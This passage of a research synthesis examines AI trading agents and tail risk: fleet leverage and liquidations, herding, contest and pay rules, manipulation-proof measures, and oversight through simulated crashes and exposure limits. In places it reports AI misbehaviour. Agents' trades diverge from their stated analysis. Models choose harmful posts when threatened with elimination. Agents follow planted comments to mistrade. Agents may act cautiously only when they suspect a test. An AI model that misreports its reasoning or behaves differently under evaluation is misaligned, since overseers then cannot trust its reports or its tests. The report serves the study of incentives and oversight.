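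To see whether the agents adjusted to risk, the researchers sorted 6,400 completed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. Typical price movements were 5.7 times as large in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, an adverse move of about 20% uses up the money behind a position. A move of that size is about 13 standard deviations of daily price movement in the calmest group, but only 2.3 in the most volatile. The same leverage therefore carried much more tail risk in volatile assets, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

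Liquidations were also concentrated in agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at the maximum. These agents held about 11% of positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%). Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of other agents' positions. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Customers chose these settings themselves, and those who picked the most active one may also have given riskier instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the slider alone caused the losses.

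The software also influenced what the agents bought. One of the lists it showed them gave the three assets with the largest gains. Agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Since those two assets were otherwise much alike, the difference is good evidence that the list itself changed the agents' choices.

Reasoning about the danger had less effect. Agents calculated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but the calculation didn't change the position sizes they chose. Positions opened with this calculation were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others, probably because agents were more likely to do the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

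The paper concludes that the operating software determined behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. This is convincing for leverage, but the fleets were poorly suited to comparing models. All the agents in the first fleet used the same model, and on one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents in the second shared another. With so little variation in models, differences between agents had to come from something else. A separate test gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But it covered only seven days and didn't let the models' choices affect later situations.

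### Market exposure that looks like skill

Settings that determine how much an agent invests can also determine its rank. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measured this in 91 simulated runs of six models, covering the rising US share market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Beta is how much a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is the return left after accounting for beta and for exposure to styles such as growth shares.

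In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but one year of returns is only enough to detect a very large one. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that just included zero. The agents' trades also did about as well as trades in random shares from the same industries on the same days.

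Suppose two agents have no skill and betas of 0.3 and 0.9. In the 2026 market, which rose 12.1%, they would have earned about 3.6% and 10.9% from market exposure alone. In 2022, when the market fell 18.6%, they would have lost about 5.6% and 16.7%. The more exposed agent would rank first in 2026 and last in 2022. An operator that kept only the top-ranked agents after a good year would therefore favour those most exposed to the next fall, much as selecting agents on their record in a calm period favours sellers of crash insurance.

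Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, make the same criticism of leaderboards, arguing that a single period's return depends mostly on the path the market took and on which level of risk happened to suit it. Their benchmark therefore grades an agent's decisions as well as its profits. They tested five models, each in two modes, on a year of past prices. The model with the best decision scores did not have the best Sharpe ratio. After trading costs, the agents beat cautious benchmarks but did not clearly beat the share index.

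These studies provide less evidence about catastrophic losses than the fleet record does. The agents in the 91 runs couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices, and on average they kept about half their money in cash. They also became more cautious as losses mounted, which is the opposite of gambling for resurrection, though their timing was costly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low point in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

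### Agents that make the same trade

Cautious agents can still cause trouble if they all sell at once. In the first production fleet, where every agent used the same model, there were 3,878 episodes of at least ten accounts selling within the same ten minutes. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks.

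Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different models behave alike. They gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied in price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained, then compared the remainders for each pair of models. The higher two models scored on general tests, the more similar their remainders were. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

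This similarity limits how much diversification can help. If N models each have variance σ² in this part of their trades, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average trade is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks only the first term. With the paper's estimates of 0.021 for σ² and 0.010 for ρσ², the average trade of eight models has a variance of about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent.

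The link with capability is plausible but rests on little data. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The remaining trades also aren't necessarily mistakes, since a model may have had good reason to respond to a trend or an analyst's opinion.

Acting alike helps keep prices accurate when the agents have good information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of these traders with language-model agents that saw an estimate of the true value. The price then stayed closer to the true value, because the agents all bought when it was too low and sold when it was too high.

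The effect reversed when the agents shared bad information. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. With only language-model agents in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

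The simulation doesn't fully support the paper's title. Each market contained copies of one model, so the agents would have acted alike however capable it was, and they were partly following an instruction. The evidence that capable models from different companies act alike comes from the separate test with 64 situations. Given both results, it is reasonable to worry that many capable agents could make the same mistake, but nobody has yet shown this happening in a market that mixes models. A contest would do little to discourage such a mistake, because a loss that the contestants share hardly changes their ranking.

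### Incompetence, settings or competition

A trading agent can lose heavily because it trades badly, people chose dangerous settings for it, or it gambled to get ahead of its rivals. The pattern of gains and losses gives some clues about the cause. A tail-risk strategy would usually show a profit over a few weeks, but most accounts in both Alpha Arena seasons lost money. In the second production fleet, only 41% of trades made money over four days in August, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

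The fleet suffered rare, severe losses. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* attributes 74% of the fleet's gross losses to the 3.2% of positions that ended in liquidation. But the agents didn't get steady gains in return for that risk, so taking it would have been a poor way to win a contest.

The agents lost money partly because they closed positions at bad times. About 43% of the fleet's positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, and nearly half of those closed at a loss. Selling automatically after a 2% fall or a 4% rise would have improved the average result by an estimated 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing the worst losses. None of the 16 exit rules tested in the paper would have made the fleet profitable, so the agents were also choosing poor trades.

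Settings and software can cause large losses even when the agent's plan is sound. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exits meant to protect them. Instructions can also reduce risk. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested adding an instruction for GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or hostile. The instruction cut the share held in stocks by about 30 percentage points and the largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points.

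Competition is the hardest of the three causes to detect. A model's explanation of its trades is weak evidence, since Qu and Chen found that agents' portfolios often didn't follow their stated analysis. Customers who want to top a leaderboard could also set their agents to take more risk, so competition would lead the agents to take tail risks even if the agents themselves weren't responding to rivals.

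Alpha Arena's records could help separate these explanations. 新浪网 reports that Nof1 published the prompts, reasoning and orders from the four-condition season. The conditions ran at the same time on the same prices, so researchers could compare how one model changed its leverage after losses in the baseline and rank-aware conditions. If the model was chasing losses out of poor judgement, its leverage should have risen in both. If it was trying to catch up with its rivals, leverage should have risen more in the rank-aware condition. If a setting fixed its leverage, losses should not have changed it in either.

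Such a comparison would still cover only one contest with a visible ranking. Nof1 plans a longer season with more control groups, but the season had not started by late November 2026.

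## Scoring and pay rules that remove the reward for tail risk

When a scoring rule makes a tail risk worth taking, a principal can try changing the rule. The simplest change is to score agents on their results instead of their ranks. In the running example, the steady strategy then averages 5 a round and the tail-risk strategy averages 1.4, so an agent no longer gains by taking the tail risk.

The drawback is that results include luck that affects every agent equally, which ranking filters out. If a good market adds 20 to every result and a bad one subtracts 20, a steady agent that would otherwise earn 5 earns 25 or −15, and the principal can't learn much about the agent from either figure.

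A principal can also remove shared luck without ranking agents, by subtracting the rivals' average from each agent's result. The size of a loss still affects the score. Against steady rivals, a steady agent scores 0 and a tail-risk agent averages −3.6. The steady agent's advantage of 3.6 stays the same whatever the rivals do, even if one crash triggers every loss. If ten tail-risk agents all lost in the same crash, each would score 0 in every round. An agent that switched to the steady strategy would score −1 in nine rounds out of ten and +45 in the crash, for an average of 3.6.

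GRPO also subtracts a group average, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the benefit. With any group average, the steady agent trails by 1 a round until the crash, so an operator who drops below-average agents would drop it. An agent can also raise its score by harming its rivals. Subtracting an outside benchmark instead, such as a share index, largely avoids that last problem.

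Removing the contest doesn't remove all the gambling, at least in people. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, turned Seel and Strack's model into a laboratory game. Each player watched a project whose value started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, tending to fall over time. Players could stop at any time, and the player with the higher final value won €1.50. In a version without a rival, standard theory predicts that everyone would stop immediately.

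Players kept going both with and without a contest, and the overall pattern was similar. When the downward tendency was strongest, they were even less likely to stop immediately if there was no contest. Some seem to have enjoyed the gamble. The language models that kept betting on a losing slot machine also had no rivals, so an absolute score in the prompt may not be enough to stop a model from gambling.

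### Flatter prizes and penalties for coming last

Sometimes a principal has to rank agents, for example because a judge can tell which of two reports is better but can't score either one reliably. The principal can still change the prizes, for example by dividing a fixed budget equally among the top few of ten agents. The table shows the share of the budget that one agent can expect against nine steady rivals.

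| Number of equal prizes | Steady | Tail-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

Adding prizes makes the tail-risk strategy less attractive, but it keeps its advantage until nine out of ten agents win something. If it lost only one time in 100, it would still be slightly ahead with nine prizes, winning an expected 11% of the prizes. In general, equal prizes favour this gamble against steady rivals whenever the chance of a loss is smaller than the share of agents that win nothing.

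Raising the lowest prize can make matters worse. In the model of Fang and colleagues, only the amount by which each prize exceeds the lowest one affects risk-taking. With n contestants who have an average result of μ, and prizes ordered from v₁ (lowest) to vₙ (highest), the highest result anyone aims for is

μn(vₙ − v₁) / Σ(vᵢ − v₁).

Suppose ten contestants average 5, first place pays 3, last place pays nothing and the other eight places pay 1 each. Results then range from 0 to 13.6. If the principal moves 0.9 from first place to last, so that they pay 2.1 and 0.9, the range widens to 30. The more equal prizes encourage contestants to gamble for first because last place now pays almost as much as the middle places, so they have little to lose.

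Punishing only the worst performer encourages competitors to risk rare losses. Fang and colleagues apply this finding to young fund managers, whose chance of dismissal rises steeply near the bottom of the rankings. The model predicts that these managers will choose investments with negative skew, a pattern that researchers studying volatility would probably miss.

Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, proposes keeping the prize for first place and adding a penalty for last place. In his model, contestants choose both their effort and the variance of their output. By setting both the prize and the penalty, the organiser can control effort and risk separately and eliminate risk-seeking where it is wasteful.

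The penalty has to be much larger to deter a bet that rarely loses. Suppose the agent that finishes alone in last place pays a fine. If all ten agents play steady, they tie, nobody pays, and each expects a tenth of the prize. An agent that switches to the tail-risk strategy wins the prize nine times in ten and pays the fine the other time, so the fine must exceed eight times the prize to deter it. For a bet with equal chances of a gain and a loss, a fine of just over 0.8 times the prize would be enough. For a loss that comes once in 1,000 rounds, the fine would have to be about 900 times the prize.

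Limited liability may make such fines impossible. If an agent can lose at most three times the prize, the tail-risk strategy is still worth 0.6 of a prize, compared with 0.1 for the steady one. The principal could give every agent something to lose by paying each one eight prizes' worth in advance and taking it back from whoever comes last. But with ten agents, that would cost about 80 prizes a round to protect a contest that has only one prize.

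A fine for finishing last doesn't deter gambling if tied agents share it. Ten steady agents would each expect to pay a tenth of the fine, which is also what a gambler expects to pay. If all the agents are already gambling, the fine can keep them gambling, because finishing last by 1 incurs the same fine as finishing last by 46. One steady agent among nine gamblers finishes alone in last place whenever all nine earn 6, which happens 39% of the time. With a fine of ten prizes, it would lose 3.9 prizes a round on average, compared with 0.3 if it gambled too.

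Penalties for coming last don't necessarily reduce effort. *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which contests with incentives at both the top and the bottom produced the most effort, especially in larger groups. The experiment was about effort, so it doesn't show whether the penalty restrained risk-taking.

### Deferred prizes and clawback

A principal can also hold back the prize and cancel it if the winner suffers a large loss before the payment date. Against nine steady rivals, an agent that keeps using the tail-risk strategy has a 90% chance of winning the first round and an 81% chance of still being entitled to the prize after the second. It takes 22 rounds in all for that chance to fall below 10%, which is what a steady agent could expect. If the loss came once in 1,000 rounds, it would take about 2,300 rounds.

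An agent that wins and then switches to the steady strategy keeps its 90% chance however long the principal waits. Deferral works better when the danger outlasts the decision that created it. For example, a program with a missing check can fail years after a coding agent wrote it, and the agent can't undo that risk by working carefully on its next task. Even then, with a 1% chance of failure each month, the principal would have to wait 19 years for the agent's chance of keeping the prize to drop below 10%.

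Regulators and banks proposed rules of this kind for bankers' bonuses after the 2008 crisis. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* quotes a shareholder report in which the Swiss bank UBS explained its subprime mortgage losses. UBS concluded that its pay system had not effectively distinguished returns due to skill from returns due to cheap funding. This supports changing bonuses, but it is one bank's account, and it doesn't test whether deferring bonuses would have changed its traders' choices.

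Many hedge funds have a high-water mark, which means they charge performance fees only on gains above the fund's previous peak, but this protects only investors who stay. Suppose a fund gains 20, the manager collects a fee of 4, and the fund then loses 20. Investors who stay pay no fee on the next 20 of gains, but if they leave or the fund closes, the manager keeps the 4 even though they made no profit.

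Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, compared the performance fees in hedge fund contracts with what investors paid, using data on nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The contracts set an average fee of 19% of profits, but investors paid 49.6% of their combined profits. About half of the difference arose because losses in one fund didn't reduce the fees investors owed to another. In 2008, for example, the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. Most of the rest arose because investors withdrew money, or managers closed funds, before the funds had recovered past losses.

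In a later version, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021) report that subsequent losses wiped out 60% of the gains on which investors had paid fees. Funds that lost money over their whole lives still collected performance fees worth about 0.8% of assets a year. Private equity funds also typically charge 20% of profits, and they ended up with about 22% of profits. One likely reason is that they usually lock investors in for years, although the two industries also take different risks.

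Ordinary bad years reduce profits just as tail losses do, so we can't tell from these figures how many managers gambled. The figures do show how easily a rule that relies on future fees stops working when either side can leave.

A manager with a lot of future income at stake has a reason to keep the fund open. Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Risking or Derisking*, estimated the value of hedge fund managers' future pay from 1994 to 2015. About 40% came from management fees, which are a fixed percentage of assets, and about 30% from performance fees. When management fees made up a larger share, managers took less risk and their funds were less likely to close. An increase in that share from the bottom tenth to the top tenth was associated with a 0.24 percentage point drop in monthly volatility. This supports the idea that people take fewer risks when they have something to lose, but it is weaker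 evidence about hidden tail risk, which volatility can miss.

### Payment dates that depend on the record

Makarov and Plantin set out to design a contract that completely removes the incentive to gamble. In their model, neither the manager nor the investors know at first how skilled the manager is. Both learn about the manager's skill from the fund's returns, and a better reputation brings in more money and higher fees. The manager can also secretly place bets with any pattern of gains and losses, as long as they earn nothing on average.

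Such a bet raises a manager's average future pay when each gain in reputation adds more to pay than the last. Suppose investors think a manager has a 50% chance of being skilled, and a bet has a 10 in 11 chance of raising that estimate to 55% and a 1 in 11 chance of reducing it to zero. If future pay is proportional to the square of the estimate, the bet raises average pay by 10%. If pay is proportional to the estimate, the bet leaves average pay unchanged.

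Gambling is most attractive in the model when skilled managers earn a lot for the risk they take, when their skill works for large funds, and when the manager is impatient. Managers who looked promising and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. The model allows any kind of bet, but in a simplified version the best choice is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise to the returns so that investors can't identify the trade.

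A high-water mark removes the incentive to take tail risk if investors never add or withdraw money. It generally fails when investors move money in response to performance, because the manager then also gains from running a larger fund. Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that postpones payment, because luck and skill become easier to tell apart over time. The payment date depends on the manager's cumulative performance. The promised amount also changes, so that it is always worth at least as much as the manager could earn elsewhere. Otherwise a successful manager could threaten to leave and renegotiate.

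A fixed date is riskier because a manager with a poor record has a reason to gamble just before it. An earlier version of the paper proposes two other contracts, meant to discourage gambling by making pay rise less steeply at the top. A manager who can make a binding long-term commitment promises to leave investors part of any future excess returns if she turns out to be highly skilled. When she can't make such a commitment, investors instead commit to overpaying her if she turns out to be unskilled.

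This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because their mimics know from the start that they have no skill. In practice, though, a rare crash can take decades to arrive, and few managers or investors would sign a contract that long.

### A performance measure that resists manipulation

A principal can change what it measures as well as when it pays. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* notes that some performance measures, unlike pay schemes, cannot be manipulated.

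The Sharpe ratio does not remove the reward for tail risk. Maillard (2017) notes in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that managers generally manipulate the usual measures by taking risks that variance does not reflect. Selling crash insurance is one example. Rácz (2019) describes other methods in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, such as spreading a loss over several months' reports or moving into safe assets after an early lucky gain.

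Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, worked out what a better measure must look like. A manager without special information should not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while a manager with such information should. Their measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)],

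where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the safe rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each one in years. The number ρ sets how strongly the measure penalises risk, and is usually between 2 and 4. The result is the yearly return above the safe rate that would be just as good if it carried no risk.

With ρ at 3, the formula raises each period's growth factor to the power of −2. A 6% gain becomes 0.89 and a 40% loss becomes 2.78, so one loss raises the average far more than one gain lowers it. The formula then takes the logarithm of the average and divides by −2, which turns a high average into a low score. Because the formula treats every period separately and in the same way, a manager can't improve the expected score by changing strategy after a lucky start.

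The table treats the results in the running example as percentage returns. It uses a safe rate of zero, sets ρ to 3 and gives scores per round. It also includes conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst tenth of outcomes.

| Measure | Steady | Tail-risk, before any loss | Tail-risk, long run | Lottery ticket, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5% | 6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
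| Manipulation-proof measure | 4.9% | 5.8% | −3.8% | −0.5% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 5% | 6% | −40% | −3.2% |

Under the manipulation-proof measure, gambling doesn't raise the score on average. In the long run, the tail-risk strategy scores well below the lottery ticket on this measure, although the two have the same average and spread. But before the first loss, the tail-risk strategy beats the steady one on every measure. A principal who gives a prize for the highest score rewards tail risk again, because the tail-risk strategy will usually win.

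Rácz compares the original formula with a simplified version that uses only the average and variance of returns. The simplified version scores both the tail-risk strategy and the lottery ticket at about −0.5%, so it misses the difference that matters here. The two versions gave almost the same results for 32 Hungarian funds, but Rácz recommends the original as more accurate.

The doubt ratio, a warning sign based on the simplified version, rises when returns look too smooth for their size. A 2010 study that Rácz cites found suspiciously high ratios in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those. But the ratio can't distinguish a tail-risk agent that has been lucky so far from the steady agent, because both have perfectly smooth records and therefore infinite ratios.

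### Training agents to avoid the worst outcomes

Developers can train an agent directly on CVaR, so that it improves its worst results instead of its average. CVaR takes the size of a loss into account even when the loss is very rare. For the version of the tail-risk strategy that loses 4,000 once in 1,000 rounds, the average of the worst tenth of results is −34. Value at risk, an older measure, is the result at the boundary of the worst tenth, which here is 6. An agent trained on value at risk would prefer this strategy to the steady one.

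Chen and colleagues trained an options-hedging agent on the worst 5% of its predicted outcomes. Compared with a standard hedging formula, the agent cut tail losses by 8.9% in volatile, falling markets but increased them by 7–10% in rising ones, and it earned slightly less profit on average. A simple rule with fixed settings achieved about half of the agent's overall reduction in tail losses while slightly increasing average profit.

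All five training runs beat the formula overall, but the test periods overlapped and came from a single stretch of history. A cautious estimate that allows for this ranges from a slight worsening to a reduction of about 10%. Even if the benefit is real, competition could remove it, because an operator who chose agents by their profits in a rising market would probably replace this one before the next crash.

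*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies risk-averse training to language models. It builds on methods that train a model to win as many comparisons with another model as possible, but the average win rate these methods maximize can hide consistently poor answers to some prompts. The paper replaces the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, and it counts a win only if a judge prefers the answer and the answer is also safer.

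On the worst eighth of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-averse model won 37.1% of comparisons, compared with 27.1% for a similar model trained on averages. Its lead was smaller on prompts involving severe safety violations, where it won 60.9% compared with 57.2%. A model trained on the worst eighth of outcomes did slightly worse than the model trained on averages on both severe and mild violations. Many of these differences are within the margins of error, and poor answers to an eighth of prompts are much more common than a loss that comes once in 1,000 rounds.

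Estimating the worst outcomes from a few samples also introduces a systematic error. Horwitz and colleagues show that larger samples shrink this error, but more training steps don't remove it. They estimate the error during training and subtract it. In a simulated game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the remaining error about fiftyfold.

No such correction can account for a loss that never appears in the samples. Before its first loss, the strategy that loses 4,000 has an estimated CVaR of 6. A cautious developer could allow for unseen losses by assuming the highest chance of loss consistent with the record, which after 200 rounds without a loss is about 1.5% a round at the usual 95% confidence limit. If the loss would be 4,000, the strategy's average could be as low as −54. But the developer needs to know that a loss of 4,000 is possible. The steady agent has no recorded losses either,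 so a developer who made the same allowance for it would reject it too.

### Agents that own nothing

An AI agent has no savings with which to pay a fine, but during training a developer can subtract any amount from its score, whether eight prizes or 900. The limited liability that undermines fines for people therefore need not apply. But the developer can accidentally limit the penalty by restricting rewards to a fixed range or dividing them by the group's standard deviation. Under the manipulation-proof measure, an agent that loses everything in one round scores minus infinity, and any finite number the developer uses instead also limits the penalty.

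Penalties described in a prompt are less dependable because they work only if the model responds as intended. In the social media experiment, warning models that they would be eliminated for missing a target made them choose harmful posts more often.

Deferring reward is easier with AI agents than with people in one respect, because a developer can withhold an agent's reward indefinitely without compensating it for the wait. But waiting slows down training, and the developer may have retired the model before the loss arrives. In that case, the penalty helps only if the developer uses the failure to train the model's successor. Contracts that rely on future income don't work for an AI agent unless its reward includes results from later tasks.

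An operator can get around clawback by retiring an agent after a loss and starting an identical copy with an empty record, just as a hedge fund manager can close one fund and open another. To prevent this, the principal would have to attach the record to the model and its settings, so that every copy inherits it.

A principal who runs many copies of an agent can also set one copy's losses against another's gains, which the hedge fund investors couldn't do. A single tail-risk agent beats the steady strategy in 90% of rounds. If the principal scores 100 tail-risk copies on their average result, that average beats the steady strategy in only 0.2% of rounds, because three losses are enough to pull it below 5. This works only if the losses are independent. If crashes hit all the copies at once, their average again beats the steady strategy in 90% of rounds.

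## Inspection, limits on exposure and liability

A principal who relies on scores may learn of a hidden tail risk only when the loss occurs. Other rules can take effect earlier. An overseer can inspect an agent's positions and plans or limit how much it can lose, and the law can make someone with money liable for the damage.

### Inspection and simulated crashes

Foster and Young concluded that clawbacks fail unless investors can see a manager's positions. For a simple fund, seeing them may be enough. Anyone who saw the first trade of Lo's imaginary fund could have calculated how much it would lose in a crash.

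An agent's holdings reveal less when its exposure comes from how it trades. Lo's second fund owned ordinary shares and bought more as prices fell, so a list of its holdings on a calm day would have looked harmless. An overseer can test how an AI agent would act in a crash, which isn't possible with a human manager, by copying the agent with its memory and portfolio, feeding the copy a series of falling prices, recording its orders and adding up the losses. If the agent traded like Lo's second fund, the copy would keep buying as prices fell.

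A replay also lets the overseer see a rare loss without waiting for it to happen, as long as the replay includes the trigger. The overseer still has to judge how likely the trigger is. In the running example, where the loss is 40, the steady strategy does better on average if the chance of a loss is above 2.2% a round. If the loss is 4,000, that threshold falls to about 0.025%, so the overseer should reject the risky strategy unless it has good reason to think the loss is extremely unlikely.

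Bank supervisors have tested banks against hypothetical crises since 2009. In the United States, regulators project how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and restrict payouts by those that would end up short of capital. Acharya, Berger and Roman found in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (2018) that the tested banks lent less, particularly to risky borrowers. The tests therefore seem to reduce both risk and the supply of credit. However, banks faced consequences for bad results, so we can't tell how much inspection alone would achieve.

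A bank can pass a stress test and fail soon afterwards. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia ran short of funding.

Researchers have begun to run similar simulations with AI agents. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) had agents decide when to withdraw from a mutual fund that has to sell assets at a loss to pay investors who leave. Suppose 100 investors each own a share worth $1, and the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to raise $1 in cash. If 40 leave, the fund sells $50 of assets to pay them, and the 60 who stay share the other $50. Each of those 60 has lost a sixth of their investment, so investors have more reason to leave when others are leaving.

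In a game about withdrawing money from a fund, groups of 30 Q-learning programs were much more likely to withdraw en masse when the fund held risky bonds than when it held shares, even under the same underlying conditions. The type of asset made no difference to language models. When the assets were fairly easy to sell, the language models rarely withdrew unless that was the efficient choice. Anand and colleagues recommend testing AI systems in groups, since an agent that looks safe alone may behave differently when others are withdrawing. The game had no hidden tail risk, so it doesn't show whether such tests would find one.

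The Bank of England is running simulations that focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also recommends testing how AI systems behave together, because supervisors who examine one firm at a time can't see exposures that many firms share.

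A simulated crash tests an agent only against the scenarios its designers thought of. If the test is always a 20% fall by the date the options expire, an agent that sells puts with strike prices 25% below the market will pass. A developer who then keeps the highest earners among the agents that passed will favour those whose risks lie just outside the test. Varying the scenarios and keeping them secret would make it harder for such agents to pass.

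A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. If an agent is cautious only when it suspects a test, it would look safe in every replay. Inspectors can partly check for this by comparing the agent's trades in simulated price falls with its trades on real days when prices fell by a similar amount, though the worst scenarios may have no real equivalent.

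Inspection can expose a trading firm's positions to rivals, who could copy its trades or bet against them. Firms may therefore accept disclosure to a regulator more readily than disclosure to investors. Reviewing each trade also takes time. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect AI agents to a trading account and either check what an agent is about to do or let it trade without asking. Many customers will presumably choose the second option, since approving every order defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a person to oversee every action is unlikely to be realistic, as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

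### Limits on exposure

A limit can protect a principal who does not know what the agent is planning. Capital requirements do this for banks by making the owners put up enough of their own money to absorb losses. In the earlier example of two banks, owners with capital of 10 gained from a bet that would add 20 or lose 30 with equal chance. With capital of 30, they would bear the whole loss, and the same bet would reduce their stake to 25 on average. Owners lose on average from the bet once their capital is above 20.

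It is less clear how much these rules restrain banks already in trouble. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed US banks reduced their debts to a similar extent in two periods with very different capital rules. But capital requirements are also meant to stop banks from reaching that point, and this finding provides little evidence about whether they do. The requirements also force owners to tie up more of their own money, which can make some worthwhile business unprofitable.

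For a trading agent, the closest equivalent is a cap on leverage. A fixed cap allows far more risk in volatile assets than in calm ones, as the production fleets showed. An operator could instead require every position to survive a price move of five daily standard deviations. On the fleets' figures, this rule would allow leverage of about 13 in the calmest assets and 2.3 in the most volatile.

This rule is seriously weak against hidden tail risk, because it would let an agent that sells crash insurance take an enormous position while its returns are smooth. The rule also forces agents to sell when volatility rises, and if many agents follow it, their selling can push volatility up further. An operator can add a second limit based on an assumed crash. If an agent has $10,000 and may lose no more than $2,000 when prices fall by 30%, it can hold at most about $6,700 of shares, however calm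 the market has been.

Some brokers limit losses by separating the agent's money from the rest of the customer's. Robinhood's agents can trade only in a dedicated account. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit has a similar arrangement, and the broker ThinkMarkets has an agent that can place trades but can't access client funds. These arrangements protect the customer's other savings but don't remove the incentive to gamble inside the account. A customer who funds several agents and keeps the winner may still select for agents that take tail risks.

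#### Automatic stops

An automatic stop closes an agent's positions once its losses reach a set level. This limits gradual losses but can encourage an agent to gamble when it is close to that level. Suppose an operator shuts down any agent whose balance falls to 80 or below. The agent's score is whatever it has above 80 after the next round, or zero if it has been shut down. The table shows its expected score under each strategy from the running example.

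| Balance before the round | Steady | Tail-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 23.4 |
| 84 | 9 | 9 |
| 82 | 7 | 7.2 |

The agent prefers the steady strategy until it is within 4 of the threshold, then prefers to gamble. The stop also gives the principal little protection against this gamble, because the loss comes all at once. An agent with 82 that loses 40 ends up with 42, far below the level where the stop was supposed to act.

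The operator can reduce this incentive by shrinking the agent's positions as it approaches the threshold. If the threshold is 80 and the agent may never risk more than half its distance from it in an assumed crash, it can risk 10 when it has 100 but only 1 when it has 82. However, a good agent will then take longer to recover from bad luck.

Market-wide trading halts may cause similar problems. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market could close. Breeden said in June 2026 that the Bank of England was considering "kill switches" that could halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash.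 If fast agents had access to the threshold, they might rush to sell before the market reached it, as investors appeared to do in China.

### Bankers with more to lose

An operator has little reason to pay for inspections or accept limits on its exposure if others bear the losses. Liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those losses. Some of the best evidence on whether liability reduces risk comes from nineteenth-century New England banks.

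At the time, a bank's failure could cost its managers and shareholders more than they had invested. Traditionally, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so his creditors could take it. New marital property laws protected the wife's property, so a banker who married after the change had less of his household's wealth at risk than one who had married before it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

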